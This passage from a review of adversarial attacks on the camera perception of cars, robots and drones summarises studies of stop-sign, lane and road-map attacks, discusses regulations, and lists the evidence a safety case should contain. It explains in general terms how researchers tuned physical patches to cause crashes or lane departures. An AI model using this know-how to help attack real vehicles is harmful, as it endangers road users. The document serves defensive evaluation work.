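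Attacks seem to create false obstacles more easily than they hide real ones. *ControlLoc* (2024) attacks the tracker in Baidu Apollo, a complete driving system, so that an object appears to move into or out of the car's path. In simulation, the attack succeeded 91.3% of the time when moving an object into the path and 71.3% when moving one out. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) attacked cars that share LiDAR data. Its false obstacles caused needless braking on 9 of 12 simulated roads and cut speed by an average of 52% within a second. Hiding a stopped vehicle delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases, though the difference from 9 of 12 could be due to chance. One likely reason false obstacles are easier is that a brief one is enough to trigger braking, while a real one has to be hidden in nearly every frame.

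Neither attack targeted camera segmentation, but the asymmetry probably applies there too. A tester who counts only missed pedestrians may overlook the failure an attacker can cause most easily.

### Tests of whole driving systems

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes attacks that aim to cause a particular vehicle failure from those that cause arbitrary errors without controlling their effect on the vehicle. It considers targeted attacks more effective but notes that attackers often don't know enough about the system to carry them out.

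Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from object detectors also make a car run the signs. They filmed printed signs from 4 to 45 m away, measured how often each detector missed them, and made a simulated car miss signs at the same rates. The five attacks succeeded about 45% of the time on average, but the car never ran a stop sign at 25 to 35 mph.

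The success rates overstated the attacks' effect. The most effective attack had a 71.2% success rate averaged over all distances, but the detector it was tested on couldn't detect even a clean sign beyond 20 m, so a clean sign would have scored 66% by the same calculation. At close range, where detection mattered, the attack often failed.

The tracker also helped the car, because it discards an object only after the detector has missed it for a set number of frames in a row (6 with Apollo's settings, 40 in one research system). If the detector misses the object in 60% of frames at random, the chance that it misses a given run of 6 frames is 4.7%, and the chance for a run of 40 is about one in a billion. At a miss rate of 98%, these chances rise to 89% and 45%. Real misses tend to come in runs, so dropping frames at random may have understated the effect of the older attacks.

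Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances at which the car still has to decide whether to brake. The share of runs in which the car passed the stop line rose by about 70 percentage points on average. For pedestrians, an existing patterned T-shirt caused collisions in 47% of runs, and the redesigned version did so in 82%. The finding that earlier attacks had no effect on driving therefore applies to stop signs but not to pedestrians.

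These percentages don't carry over to segmentation, but the lesson about distance does. A detector can lose a sign by missing one box, while a segmentation network has to mislabel a whole region. The printed poster tested against ICNet was best suited to a distance of about 11 m, and a car braking at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h needs 16 m to stop. If the network still labels an obstacle correctly beyond 16 m, the car will already be braking when the poster takes effect.

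In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested printed-style patches on the road surface against OpenPilot, a production system that keeps a car centred in its lane. The car limits how fast the steering can turn, so an error in a single frame moves it sideways by at most 0.3 mm at 45 mph. An attack has to keep working while the car drifts and its view changes, so Sato and colleagues predicted the car's movement while optimising the patch. The car left its lane in at least 97.5% of 80 scenarios built from recorded drives. This took 0.9 seconds on average, less than the 2.5 seconds they give as a driver's average reaction time.

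They also tested a real car with automatic emergency braking switched on, and it hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials. They fed a recorded attack into the software instead of laying a patch on the road, so the result shows what the car does with wrong lane lines, but not how reliably a printed patch would produce them there.

OpenPilot predicts lane lines as curves rather than labelling pixels. In *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen (2022) included SCNN, which does label pixels. They measured how far a simulated car strayed from the lane centre within one second when using each network, and synthesised the later camera frames from the car's changed position. The adversarial patch was 3.6 m wide and 36 m long.

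| Lane detector | Method | Accuracy under attack | Deviation, clean | Deviation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | pixel labels | 68% | 0.21 m | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | one point per image row | 60% | 0.18 m | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | fitted curves | 59% | 0.20 m | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | offsets from straight lines | 51% | 0.21 m | 0.72 m |

SCNN was the most accurate under attack, but PolyLaneNet kept the car closer to the centre. By the thresholds in the earlier OpenPilot study, SCNN's average deviation is enough to leave the lane on a local road (threshold 0.285 m) but not on a highway (0.735 m).

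Sato and Chen conclude that the usual accuracy score is a poor guide to driving, but their evidence supports this only under attack, where accuracy had little or no correlation with deviation. On clean roads the correlation was −0.57 to −0.65. They treat this as a failure of the score, although a useful accuracy score should correlate negatively with deviation, since smaller deviations are better.

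*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested patches on three complete camera-based driving agents in the CARLA simulator, without changing the agents' code. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three, but patches designed to steer it away failed on TCP and NEAT, the two agents whose steering tests the paper reports in detail. The patches changed the direction that the networks predicted, but TCP has a rule that follows the next GPS target when the prediction points too far away from it. With that rule switched off, the attack caused a lane violation. NEAT's steering command stayed correct even without the rule, probably because of the controller that turns predictions into steering.

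This is good evidence that simple rules can contain a network's error. However, Wong and colleagues tested only two locations in one virtual town. They also turned off lighting effects on the patches, which made the attack easier, and the attacker optimised against the network without accounting for the rules. Rules based on GPS can reject a wrong turn, but they can't detect a pedestrian the camera has missed.

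No published test appears to have attacked ICNet, BiSeNet, DDRNet or PIDNet in a closed loop, where the car's reaction determines the next camera frame. The nearest recent test, *Closed-Loop Evaluation of Bird's-Eye-View Maps from Cross-View Transformers* (dos Santos, Antonelo and Couto, 2026), has no attacker. It used several networks to turn camera images into segmented overhead maps, and fed each map to the same driving software in CARLA. With a perfect map, the car completed all five routes in each of two towns.

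The network with the highest mean IoU, 76.4% in the first town, failed on every route. Another network scored 71.3% and completed one. One success in five is weak evidence, but the second network also drove further before failing, 261 m against 159 m in the first town and 106 m against 27 m in the second. Its training by dos Santos and colleagues gave extra weight to curves and junctions, which make up little of a route but where the cars usually failed. The test included no other vehicles or pedestrians, so it did not measure whether the networks would miss such obstacles.

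Researchers have attacked road maps built from camera images, though only frame by frame. In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated a flashlight or a 3 m × 2 m patch beside forks and merges. A flashlight placed to make a turn appear early lowered the accuracy of the mapped road boundaries only from 48.9% to 46.2%, but the share of frames in which the planned path crossed the real road boundary rose from 10% to 27%. A flashlight placed by a generic search lowered accuracy slightly more, to 45.9%, but produced fewer unsafe paths (21%).

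*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* tested a separate driving model on images made to fool a map network. The driving model's planned path moved by 0.54 m on average, although the attacker had never used that model. A planner can correct such a shift a moment later or make it worse, and only a closed-loop test would show which happens.

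### Off-road vehicles, indoor robots and drones

An off-road vehicle has no lane markings to guide it, and the label for the ground can affect how it drives. A robotics group in Kaiserslautern uses a Unimog U5023 research truck that estimates wheel slip from the segmented surface and compares the result with a map. Deoli, Vierling and Kumar (2024) warn in *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks* that even a small change in the slip factor could cause a sudden change of speed.

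Deoli and colleagues combined two off-road datasets into 1,442 images with ten classes and trained U-Net and LinkNet, both with ResNet-50 backbones. Each scored 69% IoU on clean validation images. Under PGD with a limit on the change to each pixel value, U-Net scored 39% and LinkNet 58% on the test images. Adversarial training against that attack raised U-Net to 56% but left LinkNet at 58%. They also rebuilt the training images to contain only features that a hardened network relies on. Networks trained on these images scored 57% to 60% on clean validation images, but their label maps looked poor.

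The study reports a perturbation limit of 10 and a step size of 0.1 but not the units or the number of steps, so LinkNet's apparent advantage may reflect a weak attack. The study included no test drives of the Unimog under attack. Neither network is compact with this backbone.

An, Sevastopoulos and Makedon (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness of Indoor Robotic Navigation with Free-Space Segmentation Models*, studied a wheeled robot in university buildings. PGD attacks sometimes made the model label parts of walls as free space, and sometimes made it label free floor as obstacles. At a perturbation budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), PGD lowered a large SegFormer's mIoU from 88.1% to 78.7%. Training on pairs of clean and perturbed images, with an added loss term that keeps the network's internal features similar for the two images, raised mIoU under attack to 86.5%.

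That recovery needs to be tested against a stronger attack. PSPNet kept 73% under the same attack without any hardening, far more than it keeps under strong attacks on street scenes. Separating floor from everything else is an easier task, but the attack was probably weak too. Mixed training has also failed stronger tests before. An and colleagues didn't test how the robot drives under attack.

A slow robot is easier to protect from segmentation errors than a car is. At 1 m/s and 30 frames a second, it travels only half a metre during an error lasting 15 frames, and a bumper or short-range laser scanner can stop it independently of the camera. An attack on a robot with such a stop is more likely to leave it stuck than to cause a collision. But a laser scanner that sweeps one horizontal plane can miss a staircase going down or a table top above the beam, so mislabelling either one remains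 dangerous.

Drones have less room for error. At 10 m/s, a drone travels 5 m in 15 frames, and a small one may carry only a single camera and no second sensor because of weight. Stopping is not always safe either, since hovering in front of an obstacle that isn't there drains the battery. Shrestha and colleagues tested printed decals in a different aerial task, recognising vehicles from above. Missing a vehicle could spoil a search or make an occupied landing site look empty, but their test didn't include a drone that acts on the labels.

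### What an approver can demand

Five documents bear on the question, and none sets a minimum mIoU under attack.

| Document | Subject | Machines covered |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | safety of AI components | road vehicles |
| ISO 21448:2022 | hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough | road vehicles |
| ISO/SAE 21434:2021 | cybersecurity engineering | electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles |
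| UN Regulation 155 | cybersecurity as a condition of vehicle approval | mainly cars, vans, trucks and buses |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI | some machinery, but not cars or drones directly |

The three ISO documents are voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires them. Under ISO/PAS 8800, an approver can ask for an argument, backed by evidence, that errors in the network's output don't create an unacceptable risk. ISO 21448 covers the conditions that trigger such errors. Yan and Yin connect adversarial examples to ISO 21448, but the standard's scope excludes cybersecurity threats. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the manufacturer analyses threats and rates their impact and how feasible the attacks are, for example by the time, expertise and equipment they take.

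These analyses can both miss the threat from a poster. The safety team may consider it an attack and leave it to the security team, which may not count it as a break-in because nobody has touched the vehicle's electronics. The approver should ask which team is responsible for this threat and see that team's analysis.

Regulation 155 is binding in countries that apply it. The EU has required it for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States isn't a party to the underlying agreement. The manufacturer must have a certified cybersecurity management system and assess the risks to each vehicle type, including relevant risks that aren't on the regulation's list of threats, so an approver has grounds to ask about adversarial patches.

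The most explicit requirement is in Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have appropriate measures against inputs designed to make a model err and specifically mentions adversarial examples. However, Article 2 exempts products under EU vehicle-approval and aviation law from most of the Act, so these requirements can apply to cars and drones only through later rules under those laws.

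As adopted in 2024, the Act applies Article 15 to machinery, which includes many mobile robots, if the AI is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. This was due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2028. Robot makers can check both the date and the scope in the current consolidated text.

### Whether printed attacks matter yet

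Physical attacks on segmentation are arguably still too weak to worry about. The one printed poster tested on a street did not change the segmentation of distant parts of the scene, and billboards in simulation usually lowered mIoU by only a few points. Temporal filters, a second sensor and simple driving rules can all limit the remaining errors. Someone who wants to cause a crash also has easier methods, such as putting a real obstacle on the road.

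The absence of attacks in crash records is poor evidence that vehicles are safe from them. To recognise an attack that used a printed poster, an investigator would need the camera frames, the exact network and a reason to suspect the poster. If a car brakes briefly for nothing, the only trace may be a line in a log. We would also expect a clean record if nobody had tried an attack, so the record is a better guide to attackers' interest than to their chances of success.

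The physical tests are also inconclusive. Shrestha and colleagues' attacks with printed decals failed, but their trials couldn't rule out the 12.1% success rate they had found in simulation. Stop-sign attacks also seemed harmless to a driving system until Wang and colleagues optimised them for the right distances. Nobody appears to have optimised a street poster in this way to attack a segmentation network.

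Printed patches alone are not yet a good reason to reject a compact network for a car with an independent sensor that detects obstacles. Caution is much more justified when a machine relies on one camera and moves too fast to stop within the distance its other safeguards cover. In that case, an approver should require a physical test before allowing the machine near people.

### The evidence a safety case should contain

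A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a compact segmentation network, it should contain:

1. **The limits of use.** State the top speed, places, light and weather, and list which labels the planner uses. Results for a delivery robot at walking pace don't justify using the same network at 50 km/h.
2. **A time limit for each dangerous error.** For every hazard, such as pedestrian labelled as road or free road labelled as obstacle, calculate how many wrong frames the machine can tolerate at each distance, as in the braking example.
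3. **Attack results for the compiled network.** Add the longest run of wrong frames to the usual scores for each class and object size. Include unsuccessful attacks and their settings, so that a reviewer can judge whether the testers tried hard enough.
4. **Forced-error tests.** Overwrite the network's output in a simulator or on a closed track, for instance by deleting a pedestrian for 5, 15 and 30 frames, and record what the machine does. This tests the rest of the system without relying on anyone to find the best attack.
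5. **Closed-loop attacks.** Optimise patches for the dangerous error and the distances that matter, with the tracker and planner running. Repeat the tests with a perfect map and with each safeguard switched off in turn, to find out which part prevents the accident.
6. **Proof that the backup is independent.** Show that the second sensor can stop the machine while the camera reports free road. If there is no second sensor, show that the speed limit alone keeps the risk acceptable.
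7. **A tested response to alarms.** State whether the machine slows, stops or hands over control, and measure how often this happens on clean drives. A sudden stop can be a hazard in its own right.
8. **A threat analysis.** Say who could obtain the weights, how many vehicles share them, and how long it would take to replace them across the fleet.
9. **Records and triggers for retesting.** Save the camera frames and the network version whenever the machine brakes without an explanation. Repeat the relevant tests after any change to the weights, compiler, camera, tracker or planner.
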